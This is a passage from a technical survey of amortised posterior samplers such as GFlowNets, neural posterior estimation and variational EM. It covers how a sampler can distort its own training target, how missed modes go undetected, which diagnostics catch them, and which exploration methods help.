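*Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) again uses the learned sampler to propose each step of sequential Monte Carlo, but changes the loss. The resulting samples become off-policy training points for trajectory balance or sub-trajectory balance. In reweighted wake-sleep, the weights approximate the posterior, so errors in them change the training target. Here the weights affect only how often training visits each path, and R still determines the correct probabilities. The method covered more modes than earlier ones on several test problems, although resampling can only copy promising paths that the sampler has already proposed.

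## When does a sampler end up changing its own target?

Training with a fixed R targets the posterior wherever the training points come from, but only if R doesn't depend on the sampler. R does depend on the sampler when a generative model is learning from the sampler's output, or when a network has to estimate the likelihood. The target can also change when the sampler determines which simulations are run, or when its published answers appear in later data.

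### A model that adapts to its sampler

Wake-sleep and variational autoencoders train a generative model alongside the sampler. Both are related to expectation-maximization (EM), an older algorithm that alternates between two steps. The E-step finds the posterior over hidden causes under the current model. The M-step changes the model to raise the average of log R over causes drawn from that posterior. Variational EM uses an approximate posterior when the exact one is too hard to compute.

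Each M-step changes R and therefore the sampler's target. With exact posteriors, no round can make the data less probable under the model. With an approximate posterior, the M-step raises the ELBO, which is log Z minus the reverse KL. It can do this either by making the data more probable or by making the posterior easier for the sampler to match.

Suppose that the sampler in the four-hypothesis example must draw the two answers independently, and that training selects one of two generative models. Under the first model, the data have probability 0.1 and the posterior has its usual modes at 00 and 11. The best independent sampler puts 95% of its probability on one mode and has a reverse KL of 0.67. Under the second model, the data have probability 0.06, but the two answers are independent in the posterior, so the sampler can match it exactly. The ELBO is −2.97 for the first model and −2.81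 for the second, so training selects the second, even though the data are two-thirds more probable under the first.

In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) found systematic biases of this kind in the parameters of simple models. A crude approximation sometimes gave less bias than a more elaborate one. The bias depends on how much the KL varies between models, because a sampler that was equally poor for every model would lower all the ELBOs by the same amount and leave the choice of model unaffected.

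A sampler that can represent the posterior may still distort the model if it has missed a mode. Suppose that the generative model learns its prior, the likelihood is fixed, and every record in the dataset is the same observation. The lopsided sampler puts probability 0.97 on 00 and 0.01 on each of the others, and the M-step sets the prior to those same values. On the scale used earlier, R(00) rises from 49 to about 190 and R(11) falls from 49 to about 2. The exact posterior under the new model gives 11 a probability of 1%, so the sampler's value for 11, which was wrong under the old model, is now correct. The model's fit doesn't reveal the problem, because the data now have probability 0.192, exactly as they would after an M-step with the correct posterior.

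*GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu et al., 2023) used a GFlowNet as the sampler. In the first test, the data came from four clusters, each divided into four subclusters, and the model had to learn where the clusters were. A point might belong to the top-left part of one cluster or the top-right part of another, so the choices of cluster and subcluster are not independent. Averaged over twenty runs, the log-likelihood per point was −5.79 with exact EM, −5.77 with GFlowNet-EM, and −7.26 with a sampler that chose cluster and subcluster independently. The true cluster positions gave −5.62.

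Hu and colleagues warn that the model can reach degenerate solutions if the GFlowNet doesn't keep up with the changing R. They therefore update the model only when a moving average of the GFlowNet's loss is below a threshold. This is a weak safeguard against a missed mode, because the loss is averaged over paths from a slightly randomised version of the sampler. They also add a sleep phase and refine some of the sampler's draws with a short Markov chain. The sleep phase helps most while the model still contains the missed mode. In the example above, only 1% of sleep-phase samples would come from 11 after the M-step.

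These measures worked well for learning a grammar from English sentences. GFlowNet-EM fitted new sentences about as well as EM with exact posterior samples, with losses of 5.70 and 5.74 per word. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues added a preference for parse trees shaped like those of human annotators and gradually removed it during training. Agreement with human parses rose from an F1 score of 35 to 48 out of 100, though the fit was slightly worse. A temporary change to the target can therefore affect the model that joint training produces.

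Freezing the generative model keeps the target fixed. Hu and colleagues did this for short periods in an experiment on images, alternating 400 updates to the sampler with 400 to the model. But freezing doesn't undo earlier drift. If the prior has drifted to a probability of 0.97 for 00, a perfect sampler for the frozen model will still give 11 a probability of 0.01. To prevent the drift, the M-step must use causes from a source independent of the sampler, such as a long Markov chain.

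### When a network estimates the likelihood

A frozen model may still have a likelihood that nobody can compute. A scientific theory usually leaves many details open, and the probability of the data under the theory is a sum over all the ways to fill them in. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI that the inference machine, the network that answers queries, could also estimate these likelihoods in practice.

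They expect the resulting errors to favour some theories over others. A theory that takes a lot of computation to use is often very detailed, and gives high probability to only a few configurations of the observed variables. A network with limited computing power is likely to miss those configurations, and so to underestimate the theory's likelihood and posterior probability. For example, the equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but the network could not compute the equations' predictions accurately. It would therefore favour the approximations of chemistry and, for even larger systems, those of biology.

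We can see the size of the effect by treating the two generative models above as rival theories with equal priors. Their likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.06, so the first has a posterior probability of 62.5%. If the program instead estimates each likelihood from the ELBO of the independent sampler, the first theory's estimated likelihood is 0.051 and its posterior probability falls to 46%.

Other estimators can behave similarly. Averaging R(x)/q(x) over draws from q gives Z on average, provided q covers every hypothesis. But the lopsided network from the discussion of reweighted wake-sleep proposes 11 with probability only 0.001, so in 99% of ten-draw batches the estimate is about 51 instead of 100. In most of the others it is almost 5,000. A network trained to output likelihoods directly could err in either direction, so underestimation is a plausible tendency but won't always occur.

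This complicates the claim that the training target is external. The exact posterior depends only on the dataset, the prior and the theories' likelihoods, but the target value used in training would include the network's estimate, so a different network would give a different value. This is more of a problem than the bootstrapped flows of a GFlowNet, where R still fixes the correct solution, because here the estimate is part of R.

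The target would be the true posterior if unlimited computing power made the likelihood estimates exact. With limited power, it also depends on which theories the network can handle. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues see some benefit in this, since approximate theories are often the useful ones within their domain. However, a correct theory could lose weight for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

The effect could also reinforce itself. In this design, theories sampled from the world model generate synthetic data for training the inference machine. If the inference machine underestimated a theory's likelihood, that theory would supply fewer examples, so the machine would train on it less and might continue to underestimate its likelihood.

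Training the world model against a frozen copy of the inference machine would break this loop but keep the copy's errors. When there is enough compute, it is better to calculate the likelihood exactly or estimate it by a method that doesn't use the network. Sequential Monte Carlo is one such method, but it requires a separate run for each theory.

### Simulations chosen by the sampler

Many scientific models are programs that can simulate data but cannot compute the probability of a given dataset. Neural posterior estimation, the modern form of the sleep phase, needs only the simulations. It can waste a lot of computation because, as *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out, most parameters drawn from the prior produce simulations of little relevance to the observed data.

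Sequential neural posterior estimation works in rounds. After the first round, the program draws parameters from its current estimate of the posterior for the observed data, simulates with them, and retrains the network. Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, tested this on a problem with one unknown parameter. Sequential training used 1,800 simulations in total, while training on draws from the prior used 10,000. Both networks approximated the posterior for the observed data well, but the sequentially trained one was accurate only for data close to the observed data.

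Changing how often each parameter value is simulated also changes what the network learns. Suppose there are two possible values, a and b, with equal priors, and the observed data are four times as probable under a. The correct posterior probability of a is then 0.80. The table shows the result when each round simply uses the previous round's estimated posterior as its proposal.

| Round | Share of simulations using a | Probability of a that the network learns | After dividing out the proposal |
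|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.80 |

In the second round, a is simulated four times as often as b and is four times as likely to reproduce the data, so a outnumbers b by 16 to 1 among the simulations that match the data. Each round in effect counts the same observation again, and by the tenth round the odds exceed a million to one. Training on the simulations from all rounds together slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The probability of a is then 0.88 in round two and 0.91 in round three.

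Papamakarios and Murray prove the general rule. The network learns a distribution proportional to

posterior × proposal / prior.

*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) calls this the proposal posterior. Researchers have developed several ways to recover the true posterior from it.

**Dividing afterwards.** Papamakarios and Murray multiply the network's output by prior/proposal and rescale it, as in the table's last column. To make the calculation exact, they use Gaussian proposals, mixtures of Gaussians for the network's output, and a Gaussian or uniform prior. Dividing one Gaussian by another subtracts their precisions (one over the variance). With a flat prior, if the proposal has a precision of 5 and the network learns a precision of 4, the result has a precision of −1, so it is not a valid distribution. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference* (Greenberg,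 Nonnenmacher and Macke, 2019) reports a benchmark on which this method stopped after six rounds.

**Weighting the simulations.** A later method multiplies each simulation's loss by the ratio of the prior to the proposal. In round two of the example, the weight is 0.625 for a and 2.5 for b. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) notes that this removes both the restriction to Gaussians and the risk of stopping early. But a parameter value proposed a thousand times less often than it would be drawn from the prior has a weight of 1,000, so a few simulations can dominate training. In tests by Greenberg and colleagues, this method failed to learn the crescent shapes of a two-moons posterior.

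Greenberg and colleagues instead make the correction inside the loss. They multiply the network's output by proposal/prior, rescale it to sum to one, and train the result to match the simulations. In round two, an output of 0.80 for *a* becomes 0.94, which matches the simulations, so training doesn't change the output. An output of 0.94 would become 0.985, so training would lower the output. The correct posterior minimises this loss for any proposal, so the program can combine simulations from every round.

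The rescaling is essential. *Machine Learning-Informed 3+1 Sterile Neutrino Global Fits using Posterior Density Estimation* (2025), a particle physics application of the method, writes the loss without it, perhaps as shorthand. Taken literally, that formula makes no correction, because the factor proposal/prior doesn't depend on the network and so only adds a constant to the loss.

When the rescaling is too hard to compute, Greenberg and colleagues train the network to identify which of several parameter values produced a simulation. This fixes the ratios between the probabilities of values the prior allows, but not their total probability. The network could put 99.9% of its probability on values the prior rules out and still identify the right value every time. The earlier comparisons between 00, 01 and 10 left the probability of 11 undetermined for the same reason.

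Greenberg and colleagues saw this leakage grow over many rounds, though it didn't harm the shape of the posterior within the allowed range, so one can discard the draws outside it. Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke (2022), in *Truncated proposals for scalable and hassle-free simulation-based inference*, found that discarding draws can become impractical. For a model of a crab's neural circuit with 31 parameters, only 0.02% of draws were within the allowed range after two rounds, and virtually none after three. Forcing the network's output into the range produced false peaks at the edges of the range.

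**Truncating the prior.** Deistler and colleagues avoid the correction by drawing parameters from the prior and rejecting those that are almost impossible under the current estimate. The proposal is proportional to the prior over the remaining values, so the ratio of the two distributions is constant and cancels. If both a and b remain, the program simulates them equally often and learns 0.80 in every round. For the crab circuit, the truncation eventually rejected 99.94% of prior draws, and the method ran for all 13 rounds without difficulty. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) notes that some probability can still lie outside the prior's range, and that the program must discard draws that land there.

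Truncation can still change the target if the estimate wrongly excludes part of the posterior. Later simulations then omit that region, and the network learns to give it too little probability. On most of the benchmark tasks, truncation excluded fewer than 0.1% of true posterior samples. On a predator-prey model with 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, it excluded many of them, although the competing methods also failed there. Deistler and colleagues warn that small errors could accumulate over ten or more rounds. They also found that a method of sampling from the truncated prior that requires less computation can make proposals too narrow, which makes the next estimate even narrower.

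They check for such errors by simulating data from known parameters and testing whether the network's posterior covers them. The test parameters come from the current truncated prior, so the check can reveal a problem before a region is excluded but cannot test that region afterwards. It also averages over many simulated datasets, so it may miss an error specific to the observed one.

A network can instead learn the likelihood, using parameters from any proposal that covers the posterior, because the probability that a produces certain data doesn't depend on how often the program simulates a. *Truncated Neural Likelihood Estimation for Simulation-Based Inference in State-Space Models* (2026) takes this approach and lets the user train on all rounds, on the latest round, or on the simulations closest to the observed data. The first two options leave the likelihood unchanged, but the third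 can distort it because it selects simulations by their outcomes. For example, if the program kept only exact matches, a and b would both appear to produce the observed data every time.

Drawing posterior samples from the learned likelihood also requires a Markov chain. In most of the two-moons runs by Greenberg and colleagues, that chain did not reach both modes.

### Answers that return as data

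A deployed predictor can also influence later training through its published answers. In their 2026 paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues fix the dataset only within a training run, so the next run's data may include the predictor's earlier answers.

Suppose the evidence favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 and the predictor publishes a probability of 80%. News articles repeat the figure, and the next dataset includes those articles. If training treats them as independent evidence of the same strength, the next predictor will output 94%, and the one after that 98.5%. The same errors occur in uncorrected sequential estimation.

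The paper's system for labelling its data could prevent this. It records most sources as claims, in the form "someone claimed x", with details such as the author and date, and reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and the like. If the predictor's data shows that an article merely repeats an earlier answer, and already includes the data behind that answer, the article should leave the probability of the hypothesis at 80%. But an article that gives the figure without its source may look like independent confirmation. The paper sets requirements for the labelling but doesn't provide a complete algorithm, so it is unclear how reliably a real system could trace such claims.

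Answers can also change the events they describe, as with the bank whose high interest rates make defaults more likely. The record of a default is then accurate but reflects the forecast's influence. Defaults may become more common even if the probability of default at a given interest rate is unchanged. To distinguish a change in that probability from a change in the interest rates charged, the dataset must record the forecast and the interest rate as well as the outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no influence. Once the system is widely used, however, new data will reflect its influence, so answering such questions will depend increasingly on older data and causal assumptions.

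Finally, a sampler's answers can determine which data people collect. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. As with a learned likelihood, lending more often to one group doesn't necessarily bias the estimated repayment rate within each group, as long as the records include everything the bank used to decide. But if the bank never lends to a group, it gets no repayment data for that group, so an unfavourable forecast can go untested indefinitely.

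To detect such effects, developers could keep a dataset from before the first deployment and train a second predictor on it. If the two predictors disagree on a question for which there have been no new measurements, the later data may contain the system's own answers. This comparison becomes less useful over time because the older dataset contains nothing about later events.

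## What happens to the parts of the posterior that are never visited?

Like the bank that never lends to a group, a sampler can leave a hypothesis untested indefinitely, even when R is fixed and no published answer returns as data. Suppose that training never visits 11 in the four-hypothesis example. A sampler trained with trajectory balance can then settle on these values, with a learned Ẑ of 51:

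| Combination | R | Ẑ × sampler's probability | Sampler's probability | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 49 | 49 | 49/51 ≈ 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1/51 ≈ 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/51 ≈ 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The loss compares the second column with the third. They agree at every hypothesis that training visits, so the loss is exactly zero, although 49% of the posterior is missing. The three visited hypotheses are each almost twice as probable as they should be, but the ratios between them are correct. The loss is zero because the learned Ẑ equals the sum of R over the visited hypotheses. With the true Z of 100, every draw would have a loss of about 0.45.

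Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Boosted GFlowNets*. If a GFlowNet's average loss over its own draws is zero and its backward policy meets a mild condition, the scores implied by its flows equal R at every hypothesis it can produce and zero everywhere else.

Most networks give every hypothesis at least a tiny probability, so the loss is rarely exactly zero. This doesn't help much, because the average loss falls as the omission gets worse. If the sampler gives 11 a probability of 0.01 and fits the other three, its average loss is about 0.21. At a probability of 0.0001 the average loss is 0.008, and at one in a million it is 0.0002.

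### Few visits, little correction

As with hypotheses a and b earlier, a low probability leads to few visits and little correction. Dall'Antonia and colleagues analyze this loop by splitting the average loss into two parts, one from easily reached regions and one from the rest, each weighted by how often training visits it. Training usually fits the easily reached regions first. After that, the only remaining signal is the error in the other regions multiplied by their small share of visits.

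Training can also start the loop, because raising q(00) takes probability from hypotheses that the program has never scored. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that training can correct errors only on observed paths.

Using larger batches to find unvisited hypotheses takes a lot of computation. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) defines a sampler's reachable set as the hypotheses it produces with at least some chosen probability ε. Finding a hypothesis outside this set takes more than 1/ε draws on average, and the number grows exponentially with the number of improbable steps required. If a path requires three choices that each have probability 0.1, the sampler needs about 1,000 draws to take it once, and if it requires six such choices, the sampler needs about a million.

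Reusing old draws can worsen mode collapse if they all come from the same small region. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) names this as one of two causes of mode collapse in GFlowNets built on language models.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) shows how slow the correction can be on a simple problem. The hypotheses are positions in a row, and at each position the sampler either stops or moves on to the next. The first and last positions have high scores and the others have low ones. If the sampler is initially equally likely to stop or move on, it reaches a position N steps away with probability 0.5ᴺ.

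The experiment used 100 positions. The two ends had R = 101 and each of the 98 positions between them had R = 1, so the sampler should stop at the first position with probability 101/300, or about 34%. The untrained sampler has about a one in 6 × 10²⁹ chance of reaching the far end.

Training has two opposite effects on this chance. The sampler learns to spread its draws evenly over the low-scoring positions it has visited, which takes it further along the row. But it also learns to stop at the first position. A sampler that fitted the first 11 positions perfectly and gave the others no probability would stop at the first 91% of the time. On-policy trajectory balance first reached the far end after about 190,000 draws and had still not converged after 200,000.

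*Avoid What You Know* (2026) notes that mixing uniformly random steps into the sampler's choices gives training full support in theory. On this chain, however, the untrained sampler already takes uniformly random steps. Malek and colleagues found that occasional random steps were not enough.

### Guessing about unvisited hypotheses

The sampler on the chain had a separate parameter for each position, so training it to move on from position 40 did not change its behavior at position 41. A neural network shares parameters between hypotheses, so training it on some of them changes its output for others. This generalization can break the loop or strengthen it.

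Suppose that two networks have been trained on only 00, 01 and 10 in the four-hypothesis example, and both fit the three scores perfectly. Two patterns fit these scores equally well, and each network has learned a different one. The first has learned that R is 49 when the answers agree and 1 when they differ, so it gives 11 the correct probability of 0.49 without having visited it. The second has learned that changing either answer from 0 to 1 divides R by 49. Changing both would divide R by 49 twice, making R(11) equal to 1/49, so this network gives 11 a probability of 0.0004 and draws it about once in 2,500 draws.

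Shen and colleagues describe how typical GFlowNets are prone to generalize wrongly. The network usually maps an unfinished object directly to the probabilities of the next steps. If it learns that a step leads to high reward from one state, it may also favour that step in similar states where the result is very different. The researchers proposed also giving the network the state that each step would lead to. Because the sampler's predictions determine which states it visits next, better generalization at any point in training also improves the later training data.

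The same method can succeed or fail on closely related problems. Malek and colleagues trained samplers to produce strings of correctly nested brackets, then drew 16,000 strings from each. On-policy training produced about 15,300 different valid strings of 24 brackets, out of about 208,000 that exist, but only 23 of the 1,430 valid strings of 16 brackets. The size of the problem doesn't explain the failure, since the method failed on the smaller one.

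Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, studied generalization on a problem small enough to check completely. The hypotheses were all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours. They found that the correct flows have a structure that helps a network predict flows it has not seen. The resulting samplers were still sensitive to training on points from other sources, but the scores implied by their flows were more robust.

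Such results may not carry over to larger problems. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) derives mathematical guarantees for how well a GFlowNet generalizes and finds that a larger state space weakens them.

### Underfitting in 2023 and missed modes in 2026

A sampler can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by spreading too much probability over hypotheses with low scores. Shen and colleagues reported this in 2023, using biological design problems with few enough hypotheses to list. They compared the average score of the sampler's draws with the average under the target distribution. The sampler's average started far too low, rose very slowly, and in some cases never reached the target, even after tens of thousands of training rounds. Few people made this comparison, so Shen and colleagues warned that many GFlowNets might be oversampling poor candidates without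 their users knowing.

Those figures describe the training methods of the time. The paper's changes, including replaying high-scoring hypotheses more often, made training up to ten times as efficient. Later researchers added new losses, such as those based on the forward KL, and many exploration methods.

The average score is also a weak indicator of missing modes. In the four-hypothesis example, it is 48.0 under the posterior and 47.1 under the sampler that never produces 11.

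Missed modes remain a problem at much larger scales. Younis and colleagues used up to 262 million draws on ten-dimensional grids, most of which had about a trillion points. On a separate genome-design task with 1,024 best solutions, they compared several ways of training 64 samplers at once. Standard parallel training, with updates shared across all the samplers, found 20% of the solutions. Independent samplers found 31%, but their coverage was limited because many of them found the same solutions. The best method, which assigns each sampler its own part of the space, found 39%.

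### Would anyone notice?

Nobody can list the whole posterior on problems of this size, so developers rely on summary scores. Two common ones, the ELBO and the reverse effective sample size, use the sampler's own draws. The reverse effective sample size gives each draw the weight R(x)/q(x) and measures how equal the weights are. It is 1 if all the weights are the same and close to 0 if a few dominate.

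Both scores have counterparts that use true posterior samples. The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is the average of log R(x) − log q(x) over the posterior, which equals log Z plus the forward KL. The forward effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are, as the reverse version does, but uses posterior samples.

The table applies all four scores to the four-hypothesis example, where log Z is 4.61. The third sampler gives hypothesis 11 a probability of 0.0001 and fits the rest. For the two scores based on the sampler's draws, the table gives the values that a batch of 1,000 draws usually produces. About nine in ten such batches from the third sampler do not contain 11.

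| Sampler | ELBO | Reverse effective sample size | EUBO | Forward effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 4.61 | 1.00 | 4.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal probabilities | 3.33 | 0.52 | 5.20 | 0.52 |
| Almost never draws 11 | 3.93 | 1.00 | 8.43 | 0.0004 |

Judged on its own draws, the third sampler looks better than the one with equal probabilities, even though only the latter covers every hypothesis. The third sampler's effective sample size appears perfect because it fits the three hypotheses it covers exactly. Its ELBO is 0.67 below log Z, but detecting that gap requires knowing log Z.

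*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* proves that a sampler which exactly reproduces part of the target has a reverse effective sample size of 1, however small the part. In a 16-dimensional test with eight modes, a sampler that matched one mode scored about 0.99 while missing 87% of the probability. Trained networks that covered two modes scored between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78% to 87%.

One can instead estimate Z by a separate method, such as sequential Monte Carlo, and compare the result with the sampler's own estimate. For a sampler that never draws 11, the average weight is 51 while Z is 100, which shows that 49% of the probability is missing. But the comparison fails if the sampler reaches every mode in the wrong proportions, because the average weight still equals Z given enough draws. In one set of tests, the comparison showed nothing missing from samplers that had misallocated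 up to 64% of the probability. The effective sample size did fall in those cases, so each check can detect errors that the other misses.

Repeating the training run may not help either. On a 64-by-64 grid, Malek and colleagues' on-policy runs ended with errors that varied by less than one part in 10,000, apparently because they all stayed in the first mode they found. A developer could easily mistake such close agreement for convergence.

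### When better scores favour worse coverage

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia et al., 2024) compared a dozen sampling methods on a common set of problems, some of which had true samples and known mode locations. It also introduced a measure of coverage that is 0 if all of a sampler's draws fall in one mode and 1 if they are spread equally over all the modes.

One target was a distribution over small images of clothing. The simplest method, a single Gaussian that treats every pixel as independent, had an ELBO of −58 and a coverage of 0. A diffusion sampler, which turns noise into images in many small steps, had a coverage of 0.62 but an ELBO of about −2,600. The Gaussian therefore had a much better ELBO even though it missed nearly all of the target. The diffusion sampler did not do well either, since the samplers that avoided collapse produced poor images.

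Blessing and colleagues found that starting some samplers from a narrow distribution improved their ELBOs but made them cover fewer modes. Learning the starting distribution often had the same effect. A developer who chooses settings by the highest ELBO may therefore favor samplers that miss modes.

The upper bound is more sensitive to missing modes, but it is hard to compare across different kinds of sampler because methods that work through intermediate steps usually allow only a looser version to be computed. On the clothing images, the upper bound was 939 for the single Gaussian and about 3,900 for the diffusion sampler, so it also ranked them in the wrong order. The effective sample sizes were often close to either 0 or 1, which makes them little help in judging how severe a collapse is.

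Success on small test problems can also be misleading. Every method except the single Gaussian found all the modes of a mixture of separate peaks in two dimensions, but in 50 and 200 dimensions all except the diffusion-based methods collapsed. The seven targets based on real data, such as credit records and radar signals, had no true samples, so Blessing and colleagues could report only the ELBO for them.

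### Tests that look elsewhere

A useful test for missed regions needs points that the sampler did not choose. If the problem is small enough, one can list every hypothesis. Atanackovic and Bengio could compute their sampler's entire distribution in about ten seconds on a graphics processor. For larger problems, developers may compare the sampler's draws with a separate validation set, but this can reveal only the modes that the set contains. *GFlowState* (2026), a tool for inspecting GFlowNets, supports this comparison.

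Another option is to check many small groups of hypotheses. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) compare the sampler's probabilities with R within each group, so the unknown Z cancels. The groups must include something from the missing region. In the four-hypothesis example, if a sampler omits 11, checking 00 and 01 would show no error, but checking 00 and 11 would reveal it. The method tracked the true error closely with as little as a thousandth of the computation. Two measures common in GFlowNet research, the number of high-scoring hypotheses found and their average score, were poor guides to whether the distribution was correct.

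Simulation-based calibration gets true posterior samples from dreamed pairs, as the sleep phase of wake-sleep does. For each simulated dataset, it takes posterior draws from the sampler and records where the original hypothesis ranks among them, for example by the value of one parameter. If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely. In the four-hypothesis example, almost half of the simulations that match the observed data come from 11, so repeating this test would soon detect a sampler that never proposes 11.

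The method needs a model that can simulate data and a sampler that can be run on new datasets without retraining. Like Deistler and colleagues' check, it may miss an error confined to the real dataset. The rank test also cannot detect a sampler that always draws from the prior, whatever the data.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* proposes a test that needs no true samples, for continuous hypotheses where the program can compute the slope and curvature of R:

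1. Start many searches from widely scattered points and let each climb to a peak of R.
2. Estimate the share of the total probability around each peak from its height and curvature.
3. Draw from the sampler and assign each draw to the nearest peak.
4. Add up the shortfall at every peak that the sampler draws too rarely.

The analogue for the four hypotheses is to start at a random combination and flip one answer whenever that raises R. Half of these searches end at 11, so five searches would all miss it only 3% of the time. The sampler's low probability for 11 makes no difference, because the searches don't start from its draws.

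On three artificial targets with known answers, the test estimated the missing probability with an average error of 0.02 or less and took 2.7% of the time needed to train the sampler. This share rises with dimension, and for one target it reached about 19% at 128 dimensions. The test also includes a reliability check, which looks at whether running more searches finds more peaks. Estimates passed this check in 16 of 60 trials, and 15 of those 16 were accurate to within 0.01.

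It did much worse on a cluster of 13 atoms, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. At temperatures where several arrangements share the probability, 500 searches captured 63% of the known weight at best and often only 3% or 4%. The most probable arrangements were not always the easiest to find. In general, if each of R searches has less than a 1/R chance of reaching a mode, both the test and its self-check are likely to miss it.

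No test that evaluates the target a finite number of times at limited precision can guarantee that the sampler has missed nothing. The paper proves that for any such test, there are two targets that look the same at every evaluated point, even though the sampler has missed almost none of one and almost all of the other.

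## Which exploration methods recover missed regions, and at what price?

Training can include a missed region only if the program computes R at points there that come from something other than the current sampler's ordinary draws. Random steps, stored points, Markov chains and a second trained sampler can all supply such points. How much these points help depends partly on the loss.

### Why a squared error needs no weights

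The squared error has the same minimum wherever the training points come from, as long as the source has full support. Whitammer and colleagues describe the choice of paths as a set of weights in a problem with many objectives, one for each path. A network that can represent the posterior can meet all the objectives at once, so the weights affect only how fast training fits each one. (They matter more for a network too small to meet every objective.)

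The reverse KL is an average over the sampler's own draws, so points from another source must be weighted by q(x) divided by the source's probability of producing x, as described earlier. In the earlier example, hypotheses a and b are equally probable and q(a) is 0.99. If the source draws each half the time, each draw of b has a weight of only 0.02. The table gives the average gradient towards b when Z is known, with the reverse KL doubled for comparison.

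| Loss | Sampler's own draws | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.09 | 3.88 |
| Reverse KL, with weights | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The weights restore the on-policy average exactly, including its weak pull towards b. They can also add noise, because the weight for a hypothesis built in 50 steps is a product of 50 ratios. If each ratio is either 0.8 or 1.2, the product can range from about 0.00001 to 9,000.

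In 2022, Whitammer and colleagues compared the two losses on causal diagrams with three to five variables, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the posterior, a symmetric measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect sampler.

| Training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
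| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

Five variables allow only about 29,000 diagrams, yet on-policy training fitted the posterior badly. Adding off-policy points fixed the fit for trajectory balance but made it worse for reverse KL. The same pattern appeared in molecule design, where samplers were trained with 64 combinations of method, learning rate and target.

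On a 128-by-128 grid with four modes, exploration consisted of lowering the probability of stopping at each square. Forward-KL training found the modes sooner than trajectory balance, but left a patchy pattern inside them where the target was flat. Off-policy trajectory balance found all four modes and fitted them closely. These results made the case for off-policy training, but the exploration method was simple and the problems were small by current standards.

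### Disturbing the sampler's choices

Random mixing replaces a small share of the sampler's steps with uniformly random ones. Tempering divides the network's logits by a temperature above 1, which makes the probabilities more even. A temperature of 2 would raise the lopsided sampler's probability of drawing 11 from 0.01 to about 0.08.

Neither method reaches a mode that is many improbable steps away. If 10% of steps are random and each step has two options, a mode that requires ten choices the sampler itself never makes turns up about once in 10^13 paths.

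Adding more noise can make results worse. When Dall'Antonia and colleagues raised the noise level from 0 to 0.3 on a small grid with eight peaks, a single GFlowNet's error fell from 0.0018 to 0.0010, but it rose to 0.0017 at a noise level of 0.5. They also counted the distinct peptides that a classifier rated as very likely to kill microbes. The average was 33 without noise, about 70,000 at a noise level of 0.1, and 5,000 at 0.3. At 0.1, the standard deviation over five runs was 105,000, so a developer could not count on a result near the average.

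*Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks, Madan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the noise with differences among a network's several output layers, each of which acts as a slightly different sampler. For each path, the program picks one layer at random and uses it for every step. It then trains each layer on a random subset of the paths, so the layers should differ most in regions the program has rarely visited.

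All the layers share one backward policy so that they have the same correct flows. Giving each layer its own backward policy made learning slower and less accurate. With a shared policy, the method found 60% more modes among 120-bit strings than on-policy training, tempering or random mixing, and used about 15% more computation. The method still depends on at least one layer giving the missing region a reasonable probability.

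### Starting from points already found

A replay buffer stores finished hypotheses so that training can reuse them. A single draw from a rare mode can then contribute to many updates.

The program can train on a known hypothesis without waiting for the sampler to build it again. It starts from the finished hypothesis, uses the backward policy to choose a path back to the beginning, and trains on that path. If someone supplies 11 in the four-hypothesis example, the backward policy might choose the path through 1?. Minimizing the squared error then raises the probability of that path, even if the sampler would have taken it only once in a million draws. This recovers a known mode very efficiently, but someone or something must find the mode first.

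Local search looks for new points near the stored ones. Carter and colleagues, for example, run Markov chains that start from the stored points. A version for GFlowNets undoes the last part of a construction, rebuilds it, and accepts or rejects the new hypothesis based on its score. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also uses this version.

Local search requires many extra evaluations of R during training. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Manywell, an artificial target with very many modes, and reports the gap between the upper and lower bounds on log Z, which is zero for a perfect sampler. In 64 dimensions, local search cut the gap from 544 to 43 but raised the number of evaluations from 100 million to 290 million.

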